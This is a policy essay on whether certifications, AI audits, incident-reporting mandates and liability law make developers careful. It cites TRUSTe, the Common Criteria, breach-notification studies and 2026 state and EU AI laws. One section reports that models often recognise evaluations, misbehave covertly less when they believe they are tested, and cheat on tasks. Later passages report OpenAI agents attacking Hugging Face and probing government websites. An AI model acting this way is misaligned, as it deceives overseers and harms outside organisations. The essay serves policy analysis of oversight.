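TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year, and many visitors took its seal as a general sign of honesty. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer. He compared about half a million of the most visited websites with TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006. His data on the sites' behavior came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

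Of the 924 certified sites, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It was smaller but still present among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst risks are the most eager to seek a certificate. TRUSTe made it easy for such sites to get one by relying mainly on what sites reported about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any member needed to change its practices. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. One of its members, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that blocked attempts to remove it and reinstalled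 itself.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes misjudged sites as untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members, and that a third was on its list by mistake. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid adware or heavy emailing, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors cared about both, and the seal was a poor guide to them.

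The membership seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal had stricter entry requirements, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence that stricter requirements work, because the difference wasn't statistically significant in Edelman's regressions, and his estimate for sites with forms or downloads was in the opposite direction. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

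### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, require much more checking than TRUSTe did. A vendor states what its product is meant to protect and which threats it should protect against. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The certificate's level, from one to seven, indicates how thorough the examination was, not how secure the product is.

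The Common Criteria let vendors choose and pay the laboratory that evaluated their product, whereas government evaluators did this work under the Orange Book, an earlier American scheme. Anderson argued in 2001 that vendors would seek out the most lenient laboratory.

Vendors can also choose an easy test. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a level-four certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile and its administrators were competent. The certificate could be accurate without showing how well Windows would cope with attackers on the internet.

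In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson showed that someone with basic technical skills could tap two widely used British card terminals and record customers' PINs. One attack needed little more than a paper clip. Both terminals had passed the payment industry's security checks. The banks' trade association described such terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, although they hadn't been through the official certification process.

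Governments limited the scheme in 2014, and member countries now generally have to recognise each other's certificates only up to level two, unless the laboratory used detailed requirements that governments and vendors had agreed on together. This makes it harder for vendors to choose an easy test, but they still pay the laboratory. These cases show how a certificate can mislead, but we can't tell from them how often vendor payment was to blame without a comparison like the one in Gujarat.

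### What anyone can observe about a model's safety

Unlike a card terminal, which works the same way in a laboratory as in a shop, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

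Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that special training cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But they found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. These are older models, but the testers Axios interviewed in July 2026 said the problem was growing.

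Cheating makes scores ambiguous too. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20, for example by finding the answers. Its score is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 62.5 per cent if the tester discards those tasks. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR didn't consider its figures robust.

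The tests themselves can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found that at least 59 per cent had flaws that caused correct solutions to fail. That is about 16 per cent of the whole test, even if the other problems were all sound. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its own mathematics test. Experts can usually agree on the right answers in capability tests like these, but it is often harder to agree on whether a model has behaved safely.

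Even a perfect test score reveals little about rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, it could still fail 300 times a day if it handled a million similar requests. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more informative when the model succeeds, because a model that fails to break into a well-protected system may have needed better tools or more time, or may have held back.

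A business customer can read the developer's system card and measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes on the customer's own tasks. It can't see how securely the developer stores the model's weights or what the developer's agents do during training. An outside tester can search for dangerous behaviour more expertly, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, but usually has access to only one version of the model, for a short time. The developer can see the training data, earlier versions, internal incidents and any shortcuts it took.

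But the developer doesn't know the true chance of a catastrophe either, whereas Akerlof's car owner knows the quality of the car. An honest audit could reveal the developer's shortcuts but not the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows it.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

In 2026, two American states passed laws on AI audits, and the leading developers made voluntary commitments.

| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? |
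|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, which can use a state-designated organisation | The developer, at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Left to the parties | Left to the parties |
| White House Accord | No, it is a voluntary commitment | The developer | Not specified |
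| Pledges to embed evaluators | No | The developer | No common rule |

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

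The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. The Act lists topics the framework must cover but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. As with the Common Criteria, a company can make its audit easier by promising less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every half hour in the first half of 2026. The publicity from a bad audit might therefore matter more than the fine.

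SB 813, one of the two laws California approved in September, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their expertise and how they manage conflicts of interest, and must set procedures for suspending or removing those that fall short. Developers don't have to hire one, but a developer that does can use the audit as evidence if someone sues it over harm caused by its model, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This legal protection gives careful developers some reason to volunteer, but it may attract careless ones even more.

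AB 1405 requires auditors who do certain AI audits to join a public register, and lets people report misconduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final rule does less to stop auditors from favoring a company they hope to work for later.

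Under the White House Accord, each company works with an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether its safety controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Companies will meet to agree on standards. The accord also calls for each company to form an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Directors may be more willing than managers to hear bad news, particularly if they also choose the auditor, but the quoted text doesn't require them to choose it.

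Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed evaluators, which could give outsiders the best view because an evaluator inside the company can observe training and internal use as well as the finished model. Payment may also create less of a conflict of interest here. METR, for example, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits. But the developer still decides whom to let in and what they can see.

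### Can reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Illinois and California ban audit fees that depend on the result. This stops the crudest form of bribery, but a client can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second auditor repeat some of the work. None of the arrangements includes any of these measures.

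Defenders of client-paid audits reply that repeat business can also make auditors careful, because one scandal could cost them all their clients. Suppose an auditor has eight clients that each pay $2 million a year, and one of them will leave if it gets a bad report. An honest report would lose the auditor $2 million a year, but being caught in a lenient one could lose it all $16 million, so leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is below 12.5 per cent. If the auditor had only two such clients, leniency would pay at any chance below 50 per cent. Reputation is therefore a weaker deterrent when an auditor has few clients, and there are only about a dozen frontier developers for all the auditors to share.

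Having many clients doesn't always keep an auditor independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. A firm's reputation belongs to all its partners, but the partner who looks after a large client may have much more to lose than the others from upsetting it. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, Congress gave board committees the job of hiring auditors and created a public body to inspect audits, but left companies paying for their own audits.

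TRUSTe also had a reputation to protect. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal, which probably made the seal more valuable to less reputable sites. Edelman suggests that such a certifier can survive for years if visitors are slow to learn, or never learn, that its seal is unreliable. An AI auditor's mistakes might take even longer to emerge, because a developer can be careless for years without causing a catastrophe.

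Edelman's suggested remedies include making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, though he notes that similar lawsuits against auditors and credit-rating agencies had mixed results. The Illinois Act penalizes developers, not auditors who do poor work. It also creates no private right to sue over violations, although existing law might still allow a claim.

A court would also need to know what a competent AI audit looks like. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. An auditor would also run out of money to pay damages from a catastrophe long before a developer would. Liability could still improve audits for smaller failures, and an insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a reason to assess developers carefully.

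Audits are most promising for things that two people can check independently. An auditor can establish whether a test environment is connected to the internet, who can copy a model's weights, and whether the developer ran the tests it promised. A regulator could have someone else repeat a sample of those checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. California's agency could make such repeat checks a condition of designation when it writes its criteria.

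## Measured effects of disclosure laws

A disclosure law makes a company report what has already gone wrong, whereas an auditor looks for carelessness beforehand. Knowing that it would have to report failures may make the company more careful. The longest record comes from breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell people, and often a regulator, that their personal data were exposed. Frontier developers now face a newer version, the incident reporting mandate, which requires them to report serious safety incidents to a public authority.

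### How state breach laws became a natural experiment

California passed the first American breach notification law, SB 1386, in September 2002, and it took effect the following July. According to Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, hackers had broken into a data centre holding information about state officials, including legislators, and its managers took two months to tell the officials. The bill then passed with no votes against it. No other state had such a law until 2005. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and Alabama and South Dakota became the last states to adopt one in 2018.

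Because the laws spread slowly, researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates it with Colorado, which adopted a law, and New Mexico, which hadn't. The figures are reports of identity theft per 100,000 people:

| | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
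| Colorado (new law) | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

The law reduced reports in Colorado by an estimated 8, or about 8 per cent. This estimate assumes that without the law, reports in Colorado would have followed the same path as in New Mexico, where they were rising, and reached 97. The change in Colorado alone suggests that the law prevented only 3.5 reports, because it leaves out this expected rise. A comparison of the two states in 2007 alone makes Colorado seem slightly worse off than New Mexico.

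The comparison is valid only if the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. If a gang of fraudsters had moved to New Mexico in 2007, fraud there would have risen and Colorado's law would look more effective than it was. Using many states and years averages out accidents like this, but it doesn't help if the states that adopted early were already on a different trend. Spillovers make the law look less effective than it was, because a national retailer that improves its security in response to Colorado's law also protects its customers in New Mexico.

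### The 6 per cent estimate

In the best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. They used complaints that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009.

In a working-paper version, Romanosky and colleagues divided the eight years into half-year periods, which gave 800 observations from the 50 states. Their regression allowed for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes over time, and controlled for income, unemployment, population, other fraud and related credit laws. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which would have biased the comparison, and found no sign that they had.

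This version puts the fall in identity theft at 5.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.7 to 9.8 per cent). The result depends somewhat on the measure of identity theft. Using reports per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total reports, the fall was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. A 2008 version of the study found no statistically significant effect, as iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported at the time.

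It's also unclear what the percentage refers to. The published abstract describes a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the regression in the working paper counts reports of identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. If the laws affected only theft that began with a breach, such theft must have fallen by much more than 5.7 per cent. The fall would be about 16 per cent if breaches caused 35 per cent of identity theft, and nearly half if they caused 12 per cent. The working paper cites surveys that support both shares. A fall of nearly half is hard to believe, given that 44 per cent of identity theft victims in one FTC survey had ignored the letters telling them about a breach.

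Complaints are also a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. The FTC received about 248,000 in 2005, and a survey firm estimated 8.9 million victims that year, so fewer than 3 per cent of victims seem to have complained. A slight change in victims' willingness to complain could therefore hide or mimic a 6 per cent effect. Breach letters might themselves prompt complaints, which would make the laws look less effective. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

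### Later estimates, and which provisions matter

Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, studied a later period, from 2005 to 2017, and found a smaller effect. They estimated that adopting a law reduced reported identity theft by 2.5 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Their range overlaps with the earlier study's, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other.

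The researchers rejected difference-in-differences because the states' plotted trends weren't parallel. They instead used a statistical model that lets each state differ but assumes that the states have something in common. They also suggest that later laws might have had less effect because large companies often apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. By 2008, the states with breach laws were home to 84 per cent of American firms, so laws adopted after that mostly required companies to do what they already did.

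Kesari took another approach, called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, he built a comparison from a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix had tracked the real state closely in earlier years. He then applied this separately to the main provisions of the laws:

| Provision | Average change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first breach law | −5.6% |
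| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Notice when encrypted data are taken along with the key | −11.5% |
| A right for victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

These effects can't simply be added together, because a state may tighten several provisions at once. They also vary widely, and the right to sue preceded estimated increases in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina. Still, notifying a regulator or a credit agency seems to help more than letting victims sue, perhaps because these bodies know better than the average consumer how to use the information. Reporting every breach, however harmless, may teach people to ignore the notices.

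Romanosky and colleagues had found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones, which seems to conflict with Kesari's findings. But two of their three criteria for strictness, a right to sue and a low threshold for giving notice, had the least effect in Kesari's study. Romanosky and colleagues didn't include deadlines, which remain uncommon. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts only 20 states that set a specific number of days for notifying consumers. California, the first state to pass a notification law, set its 30-day limit in 2025.

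### Did companies become more careful?

A fall in identity theft could come entirely from consumers cancelling their cards, so it would not show that companies spend more on prevention, which matters more for underinvestment. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the usual theory that companies will spend more because they fear losing customers. One reason to doubt this is that the retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, less than $4 a record, and its quarterly profits were up 47 per cent a year later.

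Murciano-Goroff observed one kind of prevention directly. When someone visits a website, the computer that hosts it usually sends the name and version of its software. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, had kept this information for 213,810 American companies. Old versions often have known weaknesses, so the age of the software is a rough measure of how careful a company is.

To isolate the effect of California's law, he compared businesses inside and outside the state that had mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocery stores and nursing homes. He chose local businesses because companies in other states with Californian customers also had to obey the law. After the law passed, the Californian businesses ran software that was between 1.7 and 2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been, an average improvement of about ten days.

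In the data, companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack. Even if old software caused the hacks, making it 2.8 per cent newer would lower the odds of being hacked by only about half a per cent. So either disclosure laws reduced identity theft mainly through what consumers, banks and regulators did, or companies improved their security in ways that the age of their software does not reflect.

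Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their internal controls. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after the laws passed, which suggests that breaches had become a bigger financial risk to them, although holding cash doesn't make a breach less likely.

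### Why counting breaches is misleading

*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also found that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Bisogni and Asghari estimated that reported breaches rose by 11 per cent, plus or minus 12 percentage points. In states where the attorney general also published companies' notices, reported breaches rose by another 28 per cent, and this estimate was much more certain.

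Neither study can count breaches that nobody reported. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and half are publicly reported. A new law reduces the number of breaches to 80 but raises the share reported to three-quarters. Reported breaches rise from 50 to 60, so the law appears to have increased breaches even though it prevented a fifth of them. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead of breaches.

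In a 2018 study, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe cyber-attacks. They compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of a disclosed attack and by 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld one came to light. Some of the larger fall may instead be investors' reaction to the concealment. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) also warns that companies may not comply with such laws without oversight.

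Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, so a rise in reports after a mandate takes effect could even be good news.

### Publishing software flaws

Researchers have clearer evidence on a different kind of disclosure, in which someone publishes a flaw in a program so that its maker has to fix it. This is easier to study because the outcome is the number of days until the maker releases a patch, which anyone can check.

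*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on a particular day would have almost a 5 per cent chance if the flaw were public. A 2006 conference version estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source vendors, and both fixed severe flaws sooner.

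The flaws that people publish may differ from those they keep private, so comparing the two is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the effect is far larger than any found in the studies of breach laws. A published flaw is specific, the vendor can usually fix it, and customers know that attackers can use it until it is patched.

Attackers also learn about a disclosed flaw, so a faster patch doesn't always make customers safer. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, attackers got a head start, and companies were no quicker to fix the flaw. Attack code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw, which may be why many researchers give the software's maker some time before they publish.

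AI developers have one advantage in fixing disclosed flaws. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can change the safeguards for everyone who uses the model on its servers, without waiting for customers to install anything. It can't do this for copies of a model whose weights it has released. Some flaws have no known fix, and publishing them pressures a company that can respond only by withdrawing the model.

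### The AI incident reporting mandates

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
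| What a developer must report | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Similar to California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cyber-security breaches |
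| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public learns | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly report by the new office | No duty to publish incident reports |
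| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The difference in penalties is enormous. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million.

Nobody can yet say whether any of these laws has made developers more careful. California's first summary isn't due until 2027, New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the European Commission only recently gained the power to impose fines.

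Whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported depends on how each rule defines an incident, because nobody was reported hurt. California's rule on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, and the state's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the rule on deceptive models, but that rule excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour, and lawyers could argue about whether this was such a test. The European code's category for cyber-security breaches seems to fit the attack better.

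A reporting deadline also helps only if the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its report would have been due on 4 August under a 15-day limit, or 23 July under a 72-hour limit. Hugging Face had gone public before either date. A developer that monitors its agents poorly discovers incidents later, so its deadlines fall later too. Deadlines would be harder to escape if they ran from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

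Breach notification laws put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital and copies its records, the hospital has to notify its patients, but the agent's developer has no such duty.

Late notice has already been a problem for public bodies. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. A delay of weeks or months matters if a site holds personal records, because neither the agency nor the people in its files can protect themselves against an intrusion that only the developer knows about.

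### What changes when reports are confidential

A person who receives a breach letter can freeze their credit or close an account. The letter may also lead them to join a class action. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services gives victims neither a warning nor evidence for a lawsuit. A warning would be of little use for some AI harms, such as exposure to an engineered virus, which victims can't undo. But an organisation whose systems an AI agent had entered could change its passwords and check its records if it were warned, and California's law doesn't require the developer to warn it.

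Kesari's finding that notice to regulators reduces identity theft seems to give the AI mandates only limited support, because the states he studied also required companies to tell consumers. He estimated the effect of adding a regulator to a public system, which is weak evidence about a system in which only the regulator is told. State attorneys general can also sue companies and publish what they learn, whereas an emergency services office has less experience of policing companies.

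European data protection law is a closer precedent. Since May 2018, companies in the EU have had to report breaches to a national authority, which can impose large fines but usually doesn't publish the reports. Bisogni and Asghari note that Dutch companies reported 20,881 breaches in 2018, while the main count for the whole United States was 1,244. They argue that European companies over-report because they could be fined for staying silent, while a confidential report does little damage to their reputation. The American count includes only breaches that became public, so the gap exaggerates the difference in companies' behaviour. It still suggests that confidentiality encourages reporting when the penalty for silence is high. California and New York also offer confidentiality, but their penalties are low.

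More reports would be valuable even if they didn't make anyone more careful. Regulators could see which safeguards fail most often, and insurers need data on losses before they can set prices. California's reporting triggers are too narrow for this, because most of them require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to have happened. Near misses are far more common and would reveal more. Reports would also be hard to anonymize, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers. A summary detailed enough to be useful to other developers may identify the company.

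The evidence against reporting low-risk breaches probably doesn't apply to frontier AI safety reports sent to a regulator. Consumers who receive too many breach letters stop reading them, but a regulator can employ people to sort through the reports.

### How to measure the effect of an AI mandate

Researchers can't simply repeat the breach studies for frontier AI. Romanosky and colleagues had eight years of data from 50 states, and their estimate still ranged from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent. There are too few frontier developers for even that much precision, and nearly all of them do business in California, New York and Europe, which leaves almost no developers outside the laws' reach to compare them with. Developers that signed the European code chose to do so, and may already have been more careful. Comparing companies just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold would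 be fairer, but there may be only two or three on each side.

A regulator could estimate how many incidents developers leave out of their reports by having inspectors search a sample of a developer's logs without knowing what the developer had reported. Suppose the developer reports 40 incidents and the inspectors find 30, of which 20 are also in the developer's reports. The developer seems to report about two-thirds of its incidents, so the true total is probably around 60. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if both sides tend to notice the same obvious incidents, but by repeating it every year, the regulator could tell whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or more honest reporting. The regulator should start before a new rule takes effect, because it can't reconstruct the baseline afterwards.

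Studying individual flaws, as Arora and colleagues did, would be a better way to measure whether disclosure makes developers safer than studying whole companies. Developers might report hundreds of weaknesses in their safeguards each year, many of which also affect their rivals' models. Among the less serious ones, the regulator could randomly choose which to share with the other developers immediately and which to hold back for a month. Outside testers would then check how long each rival took to fix each weakness. If rivals fixed the immediately shared weaknesses much sooner, the mandate would have made models safer, and the regulator would know how many days sooner the fixes came.

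## The record of liability for software and AI

A disclosure law requires a company to tell people that it has exposed them to harm, but not to pay for the harm. Liability law can make the company pay, but software makers have seldom had to.

### How software makers avoided paying

Someone harmed by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence or under strict liability. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the maker must pay even if it was careful, but the victim must still prove that the product or activity caused the harm. American courts apply strict liability to badly manufactured products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. If the design is at fault, they usually weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

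Dean Ball describes a "liability wall" around software in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Companies sell software "as is", under non-negotiable terms that disclaim liability. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued anyway, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead.

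A contract doesn't bind third parties, but the economic loss rule limits their claims. In most American states, a person can't sue for negligence over a purely financial loss, one without injury or property damage. The rule stops one mistake from producing an endless chain of claims, but most harm from insecure software is financial. The rule defeated the banks' negligence claim over the data breach at the retailer TJX, although the court let some of their other claims continue. There are exceptions. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court allowed hospital employees to sue their employer for negligence after thieves stole their data.

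Causation is also hard to prove. A victim of identity theft may have had the same details stolen from several companies. A criminal directly causes the harm, and the customer may have neglected to install a patch. Ball adds that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a programmer owes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue the intruder, but it rules out claims under it for negligently designed software.

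Victims do better in court when software contributes to a physical injury. Courts let the families of people killed or hurt in car crashes sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling.

### What data breaches have cost

Most breach lawsuits have targeted the company that held the data, not the one that wrote the faulty software. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a known flaw in Apache Struts, a free program, about two months after a patch became available. Equifax settled for at least $700 million, according to ISS-Corporate's *Cyber Liability and the Case for Defensive Diligence*. That is about $5 for each of the 147 million people affected.

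In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower when the company had offered them free credit monitoring, a service that warns people of new debts in their name. For a company that would otherwise face a 4 per cent chance of a lawsuit, financial harm would raise the chance to about 13 per cent and credit monitoring would lower it to 0.7 per cent. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, so the offer may not be what prevents the lawsuits. But if it is, a company can reduce its legal risk after a breach without making its systems safer.

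Many claims fail because federal courts require a concrete injury, and exposure to possible fraud may not count. *When Is a Cyber Incident Likely to Be Litigated* found that this problem is common in cyber cases. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove writes on his blog TeachPrivacy that a company whose dam bursts must pay for the flooded town, while a company that loses the data of even more people often pays nothing. Shareholders who sued directors over breaches have also had little success, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Cyber Breaches*.

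Total costs are usually modest too. Romanosky studied about 12,000 cyber incidents in data that a private company had compiled for insurers, and estimated that the typical incident cost about $200,000, including legal action (RAND, *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses*, 2016). Most incidents cost a company less than 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue, compared with an estimated 5 per cent for fraud. The typical incident also cost about as much as a company's annual security budget. Such a company would gain from doubling that budget only if this prevented at least one such incident every year.

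Romanosky concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to spend more on security, but he also suggested that they might already be spending the right amount. Schneier, in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, objected that the figures leave out the costs to other people. He is right that we can't infer from low costs to companies that their spending is adequate. Those costs would be low if breaches did little harm, but also if most of the harm fell on outsiders.

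The typical figure also doesn't reflect the largest losses. ISS-Corporate cites an IBM estimate that breaches cost American organisations an average of $10.22 million in 2025, about fifty times Romanosky's typical figure. The samples differ, but a few very large losses can raise an average even when most incidents cost little.

There is very little evidence that liability has made software or data more secure. Neither of Romanosky's studies measures security. In Kesari's study, the closest test, a right to sue did less to reduce identity theft than most other provisions of breach laws. An Ohio law instead rewards companies that follow a recognised security standard by giving them a defence against some breach lawsuits (Jones Day, 2018). The law should work only if companies fear those lawsuits, and its effect on security is unknown.

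Evidence from other industries doesn't settle whether liability makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found little evidence that product liability had reduced accidents involving cars, light aircraft or vaccines. They argued that regulation and customers already gave makers of these widely sold products good reasons to be careful. Liability might matter more for frontier developers, because they face weaker regulation and their customers do little to protect outsiders.

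### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and can't exclude that liability by contract. If the maker refuses to disclose evidence, or technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. The directive exempts free open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

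Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have no remedy under it. It doesn't cover purely financial losses either. A country also has to put a directive into national law before one private party can rely on it against another, so victims in a country that misses the deadline would depend on older rules.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) sees both directives as a sign that European lawmakers recognised how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove their cases.

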